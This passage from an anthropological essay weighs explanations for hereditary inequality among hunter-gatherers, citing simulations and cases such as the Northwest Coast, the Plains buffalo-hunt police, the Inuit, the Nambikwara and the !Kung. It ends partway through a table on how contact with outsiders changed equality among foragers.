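One explanation is the need for coordination. More people in one place means more quarrels and more confusion about who should do what, a problem anthropologists call scalar stress. A small band can deal with this by splitting up. A group that cannot or does not want to split may accept a leader who settles disputes and organises work, and may reward him for it. Smith and Choi (2006), in *The Emergence of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, simulated groups in which cooperative members paid a manager a fee to punish people who shirked joint work. With their standard settings, this arrangement emerged in nearly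 90 per cent of runs. But the fee had to stay within a fairly narrow range, because people did better without a manager who charged too much.

Northwest Coast chiefs organised the salmon harvest, and everyone in the house gained from a bigger catch. But house groups were smaller on average than the communities of Native California, where chiefs had little power or wealth. If crowding were the main cause of hierarchy, chiefs should have been stronger in California. In the fee model, followers are also better off with a leader, so the model cannot explain why anyone became a slave.

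War may also help explain why some foragers had chiefs, but it explains inherited rank less well. A rich fishing site is worth attacking, and a group under threat may want a strong leader. A successful fighter can also frighten rivals or attract followers with plunder. But he can't pass on his skill in battle when he dies, as Northwest Coast families passed on rank. Raiding was common there and supplied most of the slaves, yet chiefs did not have to lead raids, and Smith and colleagues found little sign that famous warriors rose to power.

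The remaining explanation is control of resources. A family that can keep others away from the best fishing site can let them use it in return for labour, tribute or loyalty, which makes the family a patron and the others its clients. The family in control might be the first to arrive, or the one with the most allies or the best weapons. In Dow and Reed's model (*The Origins of Inequality*, 2009), people enclose the best sites first as a region becomes more productive. This divides insiders from outsiders, and a division between elites and commoners then appears at the best sites.

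### How much the holder of a rich site can take

A patron's power depends on what clients could get elsewhere. Suppose a family without its own site can produce 100 baskets of dried salmon a year at a chief's stream. The only other land open to it would yield the equivalent of 60 baskets, and moving would use up the equivalent of 5. The family would have 55 if it left, so the chief can take up to 45 of the 100 baskets before the family would do better by leaving.

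The same calculation gives very different results when the alternatives change:

| The family's alternative | What it would have after leaving | Most the chief can take |
|---|---|---|
| Poor land that yields 60 baskets | 55 | 45 |
| Free land as good as the chief's, which yields 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Another chief's equally good stream, where that chief takes 20 | 75 | 25 |
| Poor land that yields 60, but only after a dangerous journey that costs 30 | 30 | 70 |
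| None, because the worker is a captive who needs 25 baskets to survive | Nothing | 75 |

If all land is equally good, or equally poor, and some of it is free, the chief can take only the 5 baskets that someone would lose by moving. Rich land gives its holder power over others only when the free land is worse or they cannot get to it.

Even a selfish chief might not take as much as he could from each family. If taking 45 baskets from each would leave him with three families, he would get 135 baskets, whereas he would get 200 if taking only 20 from each would attract ten. A chief with plenty of salmon and too few people to process it has good reason to be generous.

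Smith and Choi also simulated this kind of patronage. They set up a grid of patches whose richness varied from 1 to 5, each starting with one agent willing to share. Random mutation introduced agents who kept a patch for themselves, patrons who defended a patch and hired workers, and clients who worked for them. A stable system of patrons and clients emerged in about a third of runs with the standard settings. When Smith and Choi doubled the return on hired labour, it dominated the population in more than 90 per cent of runs. When they made all patches equally rich or equally poor, the system effectively never emerged.

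These percentages depend on the simulation's settings, so they are not estimates of how often real foragers became unequal. Patrons and clients in the simulation also split the gains from hired labour equally by assumption. The simulation therefore helps to explain when patronage can begin, while the baskets of salmon illustrate how unequal a patron could make the terms.

### Evidence from western North America

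The Pacific coast is a good place to compare these explanations, because its peoples ranged from fairly equal plant gatherers in much of California to the slave-owning fishers further north. Smith and Codding (2021), in *Ecological variation and institutionalized inequality in hunter-gatherer societies*, compared 89 hunter-gatherer societies along the coast. They gave each society one point for ranked kin groups, one for unequal access to food and one for slavery, so scores ran from 0 to 3. They tested whether the scores correlated with the distribution of food, population pressure, scalar stress or conflict between groups. Neighbouring peoples often resemble one another because they share ancestors or borrow customs, so the statistical models allowed for history and location.

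Societies scored higher when they relied more on clumped aquatic food, mainly salmon, than on wild plants, and when people owned the places where they got it. Population pressure, scalar stress and conflict had little or no relation to the scores.

People can divide ownership of fishing sites fairly evenly, so the result is not simply true by definition. In Native California, for example, many households separately controlled resources of similar value. Whether a few families own much better sites than everyone else matters more than whether sites are owned at all. But the study compares societies on one coast at roughly one time, so it is better evidence of where hierarchy existed than of how it began.

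In 1982 the French anthropologist Alain Testart offered a related explanation, linking food storage among foragers to settled life and inequality. The connection makes sense on the Northwest Coast, where a salmon run lasted weeks and people had to eat all winter. Someone who controls the only full store in winter has more power than someone who controls a stream without fish. Singh and Glowacki count Testart's link as support for the idea that control of resources creates inequality.

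But storage alone is not enough to produce a nobility. The !Kung sometimes kept dried meat for weeks or months without developing one. In Native California, chiefs collected surplus harvests from dozens of households and gave food to those that ran short, although they kept some for themselves and their guests. Smith and Codding's newer review, *Explaining Inequality in Northwest Coast and Native California Societies*, compares surplus and storage with five other explanations: population pressure, population size, warfare, management of joint work and control of resources. It finds robust support only for control of dense, predictable and clumped resources by part of the group.

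Population pressure may still help explain when inequality began. At Bridge River, a village site in the interior of British Columbia, archaeologists found that lasting differences in wealth appeared only about 1,200 to 1,300 years ago, when the village was crowded and its salmon supply had become unreliable. The owners of a good fishing site have more power when more people need it and there are fewer fish elsewhere.

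### Why levelling did not stop the chiefs

People's vulnerability to attack and their resentment of being bossed about are not enough to make a society equal. A Northwest Coast chief was no harder to kill than a Hadza hunter, since he had to sleep and several commoners together could have overpowered him. Yet Northwest Coast societies were less equal than those of the Kalahari.

Killing a chief would not have abolished his position. A !Kung camp that kills a violent man removes the threat he posed, but when a chief died, his heir took over the fishing site with the support of relatives and of noble families in neighbouring groups. Commoners who wanted an equal share of the stream would have had to overturn a whole system of property, and many may not have wanted to. If they believed that a spirit had given the stream to the chief's ancestor, they would have seen a man who seized it as the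 upstart, and might have turned their anger on him instead of the chief. Mattison, Smith and colleagues argue in *The Evolution of Inequality* that lasting inequality depends on whether people can defend wealth and pass it on, and a salmon stream met both conditions.

Stored wealth let a chief win support in ways that a Hadza hunter cannot. A hunter's fresh meat soon spoils, and everybody in camp knows he has it. A chief could use preserved fish months later to feed allies, equip a raid or pay a carver. In his preface to Moreau's *Social inequality before farming?* (2020), Robert Kelly, an archaeologist of hunter-gatherers, argues that ambitious people get their chance when others no longer trust their sharing networks to help them through hard times. A chief's stores therefore bring him the most political support when hungry people have no one else to ask for food.

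Commoners and slaves lived so differently under the same chiefs because it was much harder for slaves to leave. Commoners could join relatives in other groups, and the risk of losing commoners restrained a chief. A slave from a distant village had no relatives nearby and would have had to travel a long way through other people's territory to get home. Commoners also had little obvious reason to take the slaves' side. Many were the chief's relatives, and members of a raiding party got some of the plunder, although the nobles kept the captives. Boehm's mechanism requires the weaker majority to unite, but on the Northwest Coast the people below the chief had different interests.

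Armed followers matter most in the Calusa case. The Northwest Coast had no organised military hierarchy, and its chiefs had limited power to coerce commoners. The Calusa ruler had full-time military specialists, who presumably lived on food that other people supplied. If they were loyal, a few fishermen could not easily have killed him at night, even if he was no stronger than they were. In that case, the Calusa lacked rough parity. Northwest Coast commoners may have had rough parity with their chiefs and still lived under them.

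Some levelling survived on the Northwest Coast, since chiefs had to be generous and competent to keep their followers. But while levelling kept Hadza hunters from becoming leaders at all, here it only limited how badly a chief could treat free people, and it did very little for slaves.

### Whether such societies are late and exceptional

Defenders of the nomadic-egalitarian model can accept all of this and reply that complex hunter-gatherers are irrelevant to most of human history. Boehm left them out of his database of 150 recent societies that he considered suitable models for the Late Pleistocene. Richard Lee has argued that researchers should discount them when studying how violence evolved. Marlowe conceded that settled foragers may have been fairly common just before the Holocene, but thought models of earlier periods should exclude them.

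The dates give this reply some support. Of the seventeen unequal cases on Singh and Glowacki's list, fifteen began within about the last 7,000 years. *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* describes institutionalised inequality as rare in the archaeological record until the Holocene, though it notes that some researchers dispute this and that earlier episodes may have come and gone. In *Dimensions, Links, and Scales in the Behavioral Ecology of Inequality*, Smith and Codding (2023) acknowledge a long gap on the Northwest Coast between the first use of salmon and the rise of hereditary inequality. Dense and predictable food may therefore be necessary for such inequality in most cases, but not sufficient.

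The claim that such societies were exceptional is weaker, because a society can occupy very little land and still contain many people. Singh and Glowacki imagine 500 equal patches of land, 499 as sparsely populated as !Kung country and one as densely populated as the most crowded forager areas of New Guinea. About a quarter of all the people would live in that one patch. Counting bands or territories can therefore mislead us about how most people lived.

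Excluding unequal foragers from the sample also risks circular reasoning. If researchers exclude them on the assumption that early humans were equal, the equality of the remaining foragers cannot be evidence about early humans. Researchers need independent evidence from the Pleistocene to justify the exclusion.

The best evidence would come from well-preserved Pleistocene sites where people relied on rich, predictable food for many generations. Archaeologists could use the chemistry of bones and teeth to see whether people stayed in one place, then compare houses, stores and graves for signs of inherited wealth. Valuable goods buried with a child suggest inheritance more strongly than goods buried with an adult, who might have earned them. If many such sites showed settled life without lasting inequality, there would be a much stronger case that complex hunter-gatherers were a late development.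 If differences in wealth kept appearing wherever a few people could control the best food, hierarchy would look like an old human response to those conditions. Rising seas have covered many of the coasts where the most useful sites would be, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that there were none.

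## Seasonal changes between hierarchy and equality

Some foragers were more equal at one time of year than at another. The Kwakiutl of the Northwest Coast had nobles and commoners all year, but rank mattered most in their winter villages, where certain dancers could act as police during the midwinter ceremony. In summer the Kwakiutl split into smaller clan groups, which were less formal and less coercive.

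The archaeologist David Wengrow and the anthropologist David Graeber generalize from cases like this in *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'* (2015), proposing that Ice Age hunter-gatherers moved "consciously and deliberately" between different political arrangements over the year. They doubt that people with as much political skill as Boehm describes would have lived under much the same system for thousands of generations. In their view, anyone who lived under strong authority for part of the year and without it for the rest would know from experience that no social order is fixed.

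They took the argument to a wider public in an essay, *How to change the course of human history* (2018), and then in a book, *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). An extract from the book, *Unfreezing the ice age* (2021), compares modern accounts of human origins to the myths of ancient Greeks and Polynesians, because both play a similar role in people's thinking.

The thesis combines three claims that need different evidence:

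1. The size of groups changed with the season.
2. Authority changed with it.
3. People chose the change deliberately.

The first claim implies little about politics, since chimpanzee parties also split and merge as the food supply changes. Wengrow and Graeber argue that humans differ because their laws, morals and rituals change as well. But the second claim could be true without the third. A father may have more power over his family on an empty coast just because nobody else is there to interfere.

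### Inuit summers and winters

The classic account of seasonal politics is a 1904–5 essay by the French sociologist Marcel Mauss with Henri Beuchat. One chapter, published in English as *The Effects of Eskimo Seasonal Variations* (2004), describes two ways of life among the Inuit and related Arctic peoples.

In summer, single families lived in tents scattered along the coast. The father decided where they went and how to divide the meat, and he could command even his adult sons, who rarely disobeyed. He had the right to punish his wife but used it cautiously because she could leave him. A hunter brought his catch to his own tent and did not have to consider anyone outside the family.

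In winter, several families shared a longhouse or a cluster of snow houses. The head of the house was usually an old man who owed his position to skill in hunting, wealth or a reputation as a shaman. He welcomed strangers, allotted places and portions of meat, and helped settle quarrels, but had little power over his housemates. They divided game among the whole house, and sometimes among the whole settlement. In Greenland, people watched jealously to make sure nobody had more than anyone else, and a house with too much had to give the surplus to poorer people. The winter group broke up around June, when each family was free to go its own way.

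The strongest authority in this account is therefore a father's over his own household. In summer, nobody commanded a group of unrelated families the way a Northwest Coast chief did. The Inuit evidence supports a seasonal change in family life and property more clearly than a change in government.

The contrast between summer and winter was also incomplete. Mauss points out that families in a longhouse kept their own lamps and sections of the house, and that the hospitality of winter continued into summer. He did no fieldwork in the Arctic. He combined reports from Greenland, Canada and Alaska, and sometimes explained away a local exception to keep the general pattern. His account is a reasonable guide to tendencies across a huge region, but not a description of one community observed for a whole year.

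The Inuit marked the difference between the seasons with rituals and taboos. On Baffin Island, people born in winter were "ptarmigans" and people born in summer were "ducks", and the two teams held a tug-of-war to decide which season would prevail. In the central Arctic, walrus skin was not allowed to touch caribou skin, and everyone stopped working on caribou hides when messengers announced the first walrus of the year. People believed that breaking these rules would drive away the game and cause famine. This suggests that they saw the two seasons as part of a sacred order rather than a political arrangement they felt free to change.

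### The buffalo-hunt police

The best evidence for temporary coercive authority comes from the Great Plains of North America. Robert Lowie, an American anthropologist, described it in a 1948 lecture that Wengrow and Graeber quote at length. For much of the year, peoples such as the Cheyenne and Lakota lived in small mobile bands. In late summer the bands gathered in large camps to hunt buffalo and hold rituals, and a police force took charge. Its members usually came from one of the men's societies, which combined military, religious and social functions.

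The police stopped anyone from hunting before the agreed time. They could take an offender's meat, whip him, destroy his property and, if he resisted, kill him. They also held back war parties and directed the movement of the camp. Most of this authority lapsed when the camp broke up, because the tribe, as Lowie put it, "simply did not exist as such" for a large part of the year.

These reports come partly from eyewitnesses. MacLeod (1937), in *Police and Punishment Among Native Americans of the Plains*, quotes Edwin Denig, who knew the peoples of the upper Missouri in the 1850s. Denig had seen the police kill two men and thrash many others for hunting too early, and he said the whole camp supported the police.

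Each family may be tempted to hunt before the others, but nearly everyone is better off if someone prevents it. If 200 families surround a herd together and kill 300 buffalo, each family gets one and a half. A man who rides out alone the night before might kill two and scare off the rest, which gains his family half an animal and leaves the other 199 with nothing. As in Smith and Choi's model of a paid manager, people also rewarded the men who policed the hunt. The police got the choicest cuts of meat, and among the Assiniboine they also collected a tax in tobacco.

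However, policing was not always limited to the summer. Among the Iowa, each of seven chiefs had two permanent guards living in his lodge. The Pawnee had village police as well as a separate force for the hunt. Cheyenne police could still exercise authority over people after the bands had scattered, and in winter they sometimes forced reluctant bands to attend an important ceremony.

Lowie said that the tribes rotated policing between societies, so that men with coercive powers one year had to obey others the next. MacLeod's evidence only partly supports this. Nine Crow societies took turns, but without a fixed rule, and one of them policed for several years running. Among the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara, the Black Mouth society always did the policing. Lowie also contrasted the harsh policing of the hunt with the gentle handling of murder, but in one Crow murder case the police flogged the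 killer and took all his horses.

MacLeod had no complete account of the police in any one tribe, so he put together examples from many. Some of these tribes also farmed, and they hunted on horseback, using animals that Europeans had brought to the Americas. His examples are therefore good evidence that people on the Plains could create a strong authority for a particular purpose, but much weaker evidence of how hunters lived before horses.

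### Nambikwara chiefs in the wet and dry seasons

Wengrow and Graeber's main example is the Nambikwara of central Brazil, whom Claude Lévi-Strauss visited in the 1930s and described in a 1944 paper on chieftainship. *La politique étrangère d'une société primitive* (Lévi-Strauss 1949) gives a similar account. In the rainy season, people lived in semi-permanent villages near the rivers and grew some manioc and maize. When the rains ended, each village split into bands of 20 or 30, which crossed the savannah looking for wild seeds, lizards and other small game.

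People chose each band's chief for his energy, initiative and daring, and the position was not inherited. His privilege of marrying several wives often left young men without one. In the 1944 account, a chief who guided his band well through the dry season could attract many followers to his village when the rains returned. There he directed house-building and gardening, and acted mainly as a mediator. The same man could lead in both seasons, but he gave firmer direction on the move than in the village. Consent was central to Lévi-Strauss's view of these groups, as Namba and Valiati (2024) stress in *Contrato e Consentimento entre os Nambiquara*.

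The Nambikwara case is the least reliable of the three. Lévi-Strauss wrote that he had lived and worked among them for almost a year. But Coelho de Souza and Fausto (2004), in *Reconquistando o campo perdido*, date his stay to June–September 1938, entirely within the dry season. If they are right, he never saw a rainy-season village in operation and had to rely on what others told him.

Later fieldworkers disagreed with Lévi-Strauss about the basic pattern. They reported that the Nambikwara lived in permanent villages with fairly varied gardens and moved around most during short periods timed to farm work. Paul Aspelin, who did fieldwork about thirty years after Lévi-Strauss, found that wet-season and dry-season activities overlapped considerably. Lévi-Strauss replied that missionaries who had known the Nambikwara for ten years confirmed the seasonal moves, and that new roads and airfields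 might have changed them since. The reply is fair, because Aspelin could not observe the 1930s, but it makes the seasonal pattern only plausible and does not confirm that authority changed with it.

Scholars also disagree about the nature of the chiefs' authority. The foreword to Kracke's *Leadership in Lowland South America* (1993) summarises work by David Price, who thought that Nambikwara leadership was based mostly on kinship and that authoritarian leaders might emerge when a group was in constant danger. On this view, a chief's power depended more on his relatives and outside threats than on the time of year.

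Lévi-Strauss paid little attention to seasonal politics. In 1949 he wrote that he would have liked to speak of a "double social organisation", but that the phrase was too strong for something so rough. Wengrow and Graeber think he did not pursue the subject because anthropologists of his time took such changes for granted. He may equally have thought the changes minor.

### Which claims the cases support

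| Case | Group size changed | Authority changed | People chose the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inuit | Yes | Partly: fathers commanded their families in summer, and heads of winter houses had little power | Little evidence: people marked the seasons strongly, but as a sacred order |
| Plains peoples | Yes, among those who scattered after the hunt | Yes, though some police were permanent | Good evidence that people appointed and limited the police, but less that they chose to disband them |
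| Nambikwara | Disputed | Disputed, and mainly a change in how the same chief led | People chose their chiefs, but there is little sign that they chose the seasonal pattern |
| Kwakiutl | Yes | Yes, but nobles and commoners remained in both seasons | Unclear, although people used different names in summer and winter |

The first claim is the safest, and only the Plains evidence strongly supports the second. The third is the weakest because it needs evidence of people's reasons. Kwakiutl names and Inuit taboos show that people knew they lived differently at different times of year, but not that they had compared several political systems and picked one for each season.

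Wengrow and Graeber acknowledge that modern foragers live on the edges of farming states and that many also farm a little. They therefore use the ethnography for ideas about what humans can do, and do not treat any recent people as a survival from the Ice Age. Lévi-Strauss took the same position in 1949, when he doubted that any living people had preserved a way of life tens of thousands of years old. He suspected that the Nambikwara had lost an earlier, more elaborate culture. Epidemics had also cut their numbers from perhaps 5,000 or 10,000 to about 2,000. Used this way, the ethnography supports the modest conclusion that foragers can change their politics during the year, but it does not indicate how many Ice Age peoples did so.

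### Choice and ecology

Manvir Singh and the anthropologist Vivek Venkataraman have objected that the thesis neglects ecology. On the Plains, for example, buffalo gathered in large herds for part of the year, so people gathered too, and their large communal hunts needed discipline. When the herds scattered, the camps broke up and people no longer needed that discipline. Lowie himself explained the police as something that accompanied large gatherings.

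Wengrow and Graeber argue that the environment does not determine the form of authority. Inuit fathers had the most power when people scattered, while the Plains police had the most when people gathered. If the same seasonal rhythm could lead to opposite political arrangements, people must have had some freedom in how they used it.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because ecology can favor different politics in different large gatherings. On the Plains, one impatient hunter could ruin a buffalo hunt for everyone, which is a good reason to have police. On the Arctic coast in winter, a family could easily have a run of bad luck, and sharing protected it better than a commander would have. The Inuit and Plains cases may therefore differ because people faced different dangers, and a few hand-picked examples cannot rule this out.

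Peoples who faced the same problem and solved it differently would be more convincing evidence. The southern Ute may be one example. According to the National Park Service, their chief had some authority over the buffalo hunt, but they do not seem to have had the kind of police force that was common on the Plains. This suggests that a communal hunt did not make police inevitable. But the Ute may have hunted in smaller groups or met smaller herds, which would make the comparison unfair.

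Ecological explanations are also compatible with deliberate choice. People who know that one man can scare off a herd may appoint police to prevent this. The Plains evidence fits this well, since chiefs in several tribes appointed police for a particular hunt or occasion. Authority there also changed when people went to war. An Omaha war party chose two of its own members to flog stragglers.

The same thing happened among some farming peoples of South America and the Caribbean. Robert Carneiro, in Kracke's volume, cites an old description of the Island Caribs, who recognised no superior in peacetime but elected captains for war and obeyed them. The season itself may therefore matter less than Wengrow and Graeber suggest. People seem to have accepted orders when a task required it, and the biggest task on the Plains came every summer.

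The thesis still seems to lack a systematic cross-cultural test. Researchers could start with an ethnographic database like the one Thomson and colleagues searched, and choose the societies before looking at their politics. For each season, they could record how many people lived together, whether anyone could punish an adult from another household, and how that power ended. If ecology explains most of the variation, coercion should be strongest during tasks that one person can spoil for everyone. If political choice matters more, peoples with similar food and tasks should often govern themselves differently. To show that the choice was deliberate, researchers would also need records of people explaining why they gave someone power and took it back.

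### Whether the evidence starts too late

Chris Knight, an anthropologist who believes that an egalitarian revolution in Africa made us human, was at first enthusiastic about this work. He hosted Wengrow and Graeber for a talk on their 2015 paper and, according to the blog Dreamflesh, introduced the talk as the most exciting event in his group's nearly forty-year history. He later sharply criticized *The Dawn of Everything*, partly because its story begins so late. Most of the early evidence that Wengrow and Graeber discuss comes from Europe within roughly the last 45,000 years, long after modern humans evolved in Africa.

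They do offer one much older case, Blombos Cave in South Africa, where people used ochre pigments 100,000 years ago and shell ornaments 70,000 years ago. Antelope teeth found there indicate that the occupants moved with the seasons. But this supports only the first of the three claims, because teeth can show when people visited a cave but not who gave orders there. So a long period of equality in Africa could have come before seasonal hierarchy in Ice Age Europe.

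Defenders of early equality can also object to the phrase "childhood of man". Woodburn and Boehm never described egalitarian foragers as naive about power, and people can understand hierarchy and still reject it in every season.

### What temporary authority means for levelling

If Ice Age foragers had anything like the Plains police, they were not equals all year round. People in a summer buffalo camp had to obey orders that the !Kung would have ridiculed. But such temporary authority does little to undermine the idea of rough parity. MacLeod notes that every able-bodied man on the Plains was a warrior who always had his own weapons, and that there was no army separate from the armed population. An Assiniboine camp of 200 tents had about 50 or 60 police. If each tent had just one armed man, the police would have faced 140 or 150 others. They could easily have overpowered one household, but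 not a whole camp that had turned against them.

Even one man could occasionally make the police back down. Around 1870, a famous Southern Cheyenne warrior who had worked as a scout for the whites and lost some of his faith in the tribe's sacred arrows refused to attend the annual ceremony for the arrows. When the police came for him, he met them with a rifle and said he would shoot to kill, and they left after talking it over.

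People also kept the authorities in check by formal means. Kansa officials whipped any policeman who failed to punish an offender. The Ponca could flog the leader of the hunt for bad judgement. A Crow police chief took three floggings for adultery from the woman's husband and his relatives without resisting.

In some ways the hunt police resembled Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy. A man who hunted early put his own gain above everyone else's, and the group used its combined strength to stop him. The main difference is that people chose the punishers in advance. But the police did more than restrain selfish people, since they also controlled war parties and forced people to attend ceremonies.

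Inuit winters also included a more familiar kind of levelling. In Alaska, leaders were in the most danger in winter, when people lived closest together. Rich men had some influence but could keep it only by regularly giving away their goods, and Mauss cites reports of villagers who killed chiefs for being too rich.

How an authority ends also matters. If the camp broke up because the buffalo had moved on, nobody had to overthrow the police. Families went home, and the police lost the people who had fed them. This ending is closer to Fried's automatic levelling than to Boehm's deliberate levelling.

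The Mandan and Hidatsa, who lived in villages, could not rely on dispersal and needed other safeguards. *The Black Mouth Society and Governance on the Great Plains* attributes the restraint of their police partly to careful selection: new members served a long probation and joined only by unanimous consent. These safeguards did not protect everyone equally. When the Hidatsa built a fort in 1862, the police chief knocked down several women with his tomahawk for disobeying him, and another policeman shot powder into a woman's back because she would not fetch poles. Her relatives were furious, but mediators calmed the quarrel.

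The Iowa chiefs' permanent guards come closest to a real exception to rough parity. But each chief had only two guards, too few to control a tribe of armed warriors, especially when the seven chiefs could watch one another.

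## Whether recent foragers can stand in for Ice Age people

Nearly all the evidence on forager politics comes from people whom outsiders described in the last few centuries. Applying it to the Ice Age takes an argument by analogy:

1. Recent mobile foragers are fairly equal.
2. Their conditions of life resemble those of the Pleistocene.
3. So Pleistocene people were fairly equal too.

The first premise holds up reasonably well, at least for men among peoples such as the Hadza and the !Kung. The second requires recent foragers to resemble Ice Age people only in the conditions that keep foragers equal, such as food that nobody can monopolise, little stored food, the freedom to move elsewhere and weapons in every man's hands. For example, getting tobacco from their neighbours probably makes little difference to the Hadza's politics, but a neighbouring state that settled their quarrels could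 make a large difference.

Critics object that recent foragers live on unusually poor land, that farmers and states have changed foragers' politics, and that researchers have picked the societies that suit the conclusion.

### Whether farmers took the best land

According to the marginal habitat hypothesis, foraging survived into recent times mainly on land nobody else wanted. If so, we have hardly any descriptions of foragers on good land, where chiefs seem most likely to appear, judging from the Northwest Coast.

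Claire Porter and Frank Marlowe tested the hypothesis in 2007, and Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues repeated the test in 2019 in *Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?* Both teams measured habitats by net primary productivity, the energy plants store in a year beyond what they use to stay alive. Satellite data give an estimate for any place on land, in grams of carbon per square metre. Both used the same standard sample of 186 pre-industrial societies, 36 of them foragers.

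In the 2007 test, the foragers' land had an average productivity of 600, compared with 737 for everyone else's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The blog post *living on edge* (2006), which quotes the paper before publication, reports that Porter and Marlowe attributed even this gap mainly to foragers in the far north, where farming is impossible. Cunningham and colleagues used 15 years of satellite data instead of five and drew circles of 15 and 120 kilometres around each society. They found that herders had the least productive land, and that foragers' land did not differ significantly in productivity from that of gardeners or intensive farmers.

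However, 36 societies with such varied habitats are too few to estimate the gap precisely. A rough calculation from the 2007 averages and their spread puts the true gap between zero and about 300. If it were 300, foragers' land would be about 40 per cent less productive than other people's.

In *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?*, Medupe, Roberts and colleagues (2023) later did find that foragers had significantly less productive land than farmers and herders, even after allowing for language family and continent. They used a database of more than a thousand societies and counted people as foragers if they depended on farming for less than 16 per cent of their living, where the earlier teams had used 10 per cent. But when they compared foragers with intensive farmers alone, in the smaller sample, the two groups' land was about equally productive.

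Medupe and colleagues doubt that productivity is a suitable test at all, and there are good reasons to agree:

- **It counts food that people cannot eat.** Rainforests score very high, but much of their growth is wood. Many of the edible plants are poisonous, scattered or high in the canopy.
- **It leaves out fish.** In the 2007 figures, !Kung country scored 472, while the land of the Bella Coola, a settled salmon-fishing people of the Northwest Coast, scored 217. The 2019 figures put the Bella Coola ahead, but they do not count salmon either.
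- **It leaves out rivers that bring water from elsewhere.** The Pokomo of Kenya irrigate the banks of the Tana River in a semi-desert, so their farmland can look poorer than it is.

The sample also leaves out much of the land along the Nile, the Yangtze and the Mississippi, because it includes only pre-industrial societies and industrial ones have long occupied that land. Singh and Glowacki point out that the tests therefore compare foragers with farmers who did not hold the richest valleys either.

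These valleys may have been worse for foragers than they look. For *Forager Habitat Quality*, Cunningham (2020) followed women gathering food in Botswana's Okavango Delta, who generally got more energy from dry ground than from wet. But he measured returns only after the women had found the food, so the result excludes search time. It also excludes men's fishing.

Marlowe (2005) also defends the analogy in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*. He points out that many of the foragers on the least productive land lived in central Australia, and no farmers could have pushed them there, because the continent had none before about 1800. He also found that foragers on richer land live more densely but not in larger local groups, which stay at around 30 people almost everywhere. If that was also true in the Pleistocene, better land alone would not have produced big villages. It might still have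 produced chiefs in places where food was concentrated enough for a few people to control.

The habitat objection is therefore fairly weak against recent foragers as a whole, but much stronger against the !Kung, whom writers most often treat as typical. Cunningham and colleagues found that !Kung land had about a third of the productivity they would expect for foragers at that latitude, which made it an extreme outlier.

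### The Kalahari debate

Richard Lee and his colleagues described the !Kung, or Ju/'hoansi, of the 1950s and 1960s as independent hunter-gatherers. In the 1980s other scholars disputed this. Excavations had shown that iron-using farmers reached parts of the Kalahari by about AD 500, much earlier than anyone had thought. Carmel Schrire suggested that the San had switched between herding and foraging from century to century. Edwin Wilmsen thought the San were probably "classless today precisely because they are the underclass in an intrusive class structure". If he was right, !Kung equality resulted from poverty under other people's rule and is weak evidence about the Ice Age.

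Lee and Jacqueline Solway, who had worked with a different San group, replied in *Foragers, Genuine or Spurious?* (Solway and Lee 1990). They accept the early date for the farmers but deny that contact always meant domination. They compare two places about 700 kilometres apart.

In western Kweneng, in the south, San had lived among the Kgalagadi, a herding people, for at least 200 years. In the nineteenth century the San hunted for furs with Kgalagadi dogs and lived in much the same material conditions as their neighbours. Colonial officers called them slaves but complained that they wandered off whenever they liked. The San became truly dependent only in the twentieth century, when the Kgalagadi dug private wells, bought ploughs and needed labour, while grazing and clearing were destroying the wild food.

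Lee worked at Dobe, in the north. A waterless belt 70 to 200 kilometres wide surrounds it. Archaeologists have found no sign that farmers or herders lived at Dobe before the twentieth century, and herders began to settle there only in the mid-1920s. The !Kung traded furs, honey and ivory for iron, tobacco and pottery.

Excavations at Cho/ana, a waterhole in northern Namibia where !Kung used to exchange gifts, support this picture. The archaeologist Andrew Smith (2001), in *Ethnohistory and Archaeology of the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, reports that hunters camped there from about 4,000 years ago. Farmers' pottery first appears in layers some 1,400 years old, but it was always scarce. His team found about 20 fragments per cubic metre, compared with 700 at a herders' site in the Cape, and could not identify any bones of domestic animals. Two older men who had lived at Cho/ana told him they used to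 walk eight days to the Kavango River, trade skins and ostrich-eggshell beads for pots, iron and glass beads, and give these to relatives and friends at home.

In rock shelters near Gaborone, pottery becomes plentiful in the layers left by hunters, and wild animal bones disappear. These hunters had probably come to depend on their farming neighbours for food. Smith concludes that the !Kung stayed independent while the hunters near Gaborone did not.

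The evidence from Dobe and Cho/ana counts heavily against treating all San as an old underclass, and so does an account from 1855. A traveller named Chapman met San near Ghanzi who hunted their own game, fought off raiders and acknowledged no chief. If subordination had made the San equal, these independent San should have had rulers. But Chapman was only passing through and could easily have missed a leader who dressed and lived like everyone else.

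But Solway and Lee claim only economic independence for Dobe, and acknowledge that it was not politically autonomous in the 1960s, when Lee was doing his fieldwork. In the drought of 1964, the herders' crops failed and their cows went dry, while the !Kung managed well enough that herders' wives gathered wild food beside them. Yet in 1963 about 460 !Kung were sharing the area with 340 other people and 2,000 cattle, and around half of the adolescent !Kung men were working with cattle at any one time.

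### Whether !Kung leaders were once stronger

The history of !Kung leadership weakens the analogy more than the history of their trade does. Singh and Glowacki cite two early accounts, by Fourie in 1928 and by Lorna Marshall, who worked with the !Kung in the 1950s. Both suggest that leaders were men who inherited their position under rules that varied by area, and both report that people regarded the leader as the true owner of the waterhole. Marshall added that visitors were supposed to ask him before taking water. She thought leaders had no power to coerce and mostly voiced what the group had already agreed, but Fourie had written that the leader had considerable influence over the life of the community.

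Polly Wiessner, who also worked with the !Kung, traced a decline in leadership to the arrival of Bantu-speaking herders in the 1920s. Tswana headmen took control of !Kung territory with state backing, and !Kung families became clients of Tswana and Herero herders. Before then, she reports, the !Kung had belonged to named groups that held land rights and whose members married outside the group.

Leaders would plausibly lose influence in these circumstances. If neighbours listen to a man because he guards the waterhole and settles disputes, he has less to offer them once a headman does both. The camps Lee visited may therefore have been more egalitarian than those of the previous generation.

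This does not show that the earlier leaders were chiefs like those of the Northwest Coast. Fourie described them as influential, which could mean only that people listened to them as Hadza listen to a respected elder. His account may also differ from Marshall's because the two described different areas or saw things differently. It is reasonable to think that the !Kung used to have leaders with a stronger claim to land and a bigger say in decisions, but there is no good evidence that these leaders could force anyone to obey.

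### Contact could make people more equal or less

Other foragers also changed when larger societies arrived, but not all in the same direction. The last column of the table is partly inference, because few observers recorded how equal people were before and after contact.

| People | What contact changed | Probable effect on equality |
|---|---|---|
| !Kung after the 1920s | Tswana headmen took over control of land | More equal among themselves, but subordinate to outsiders |
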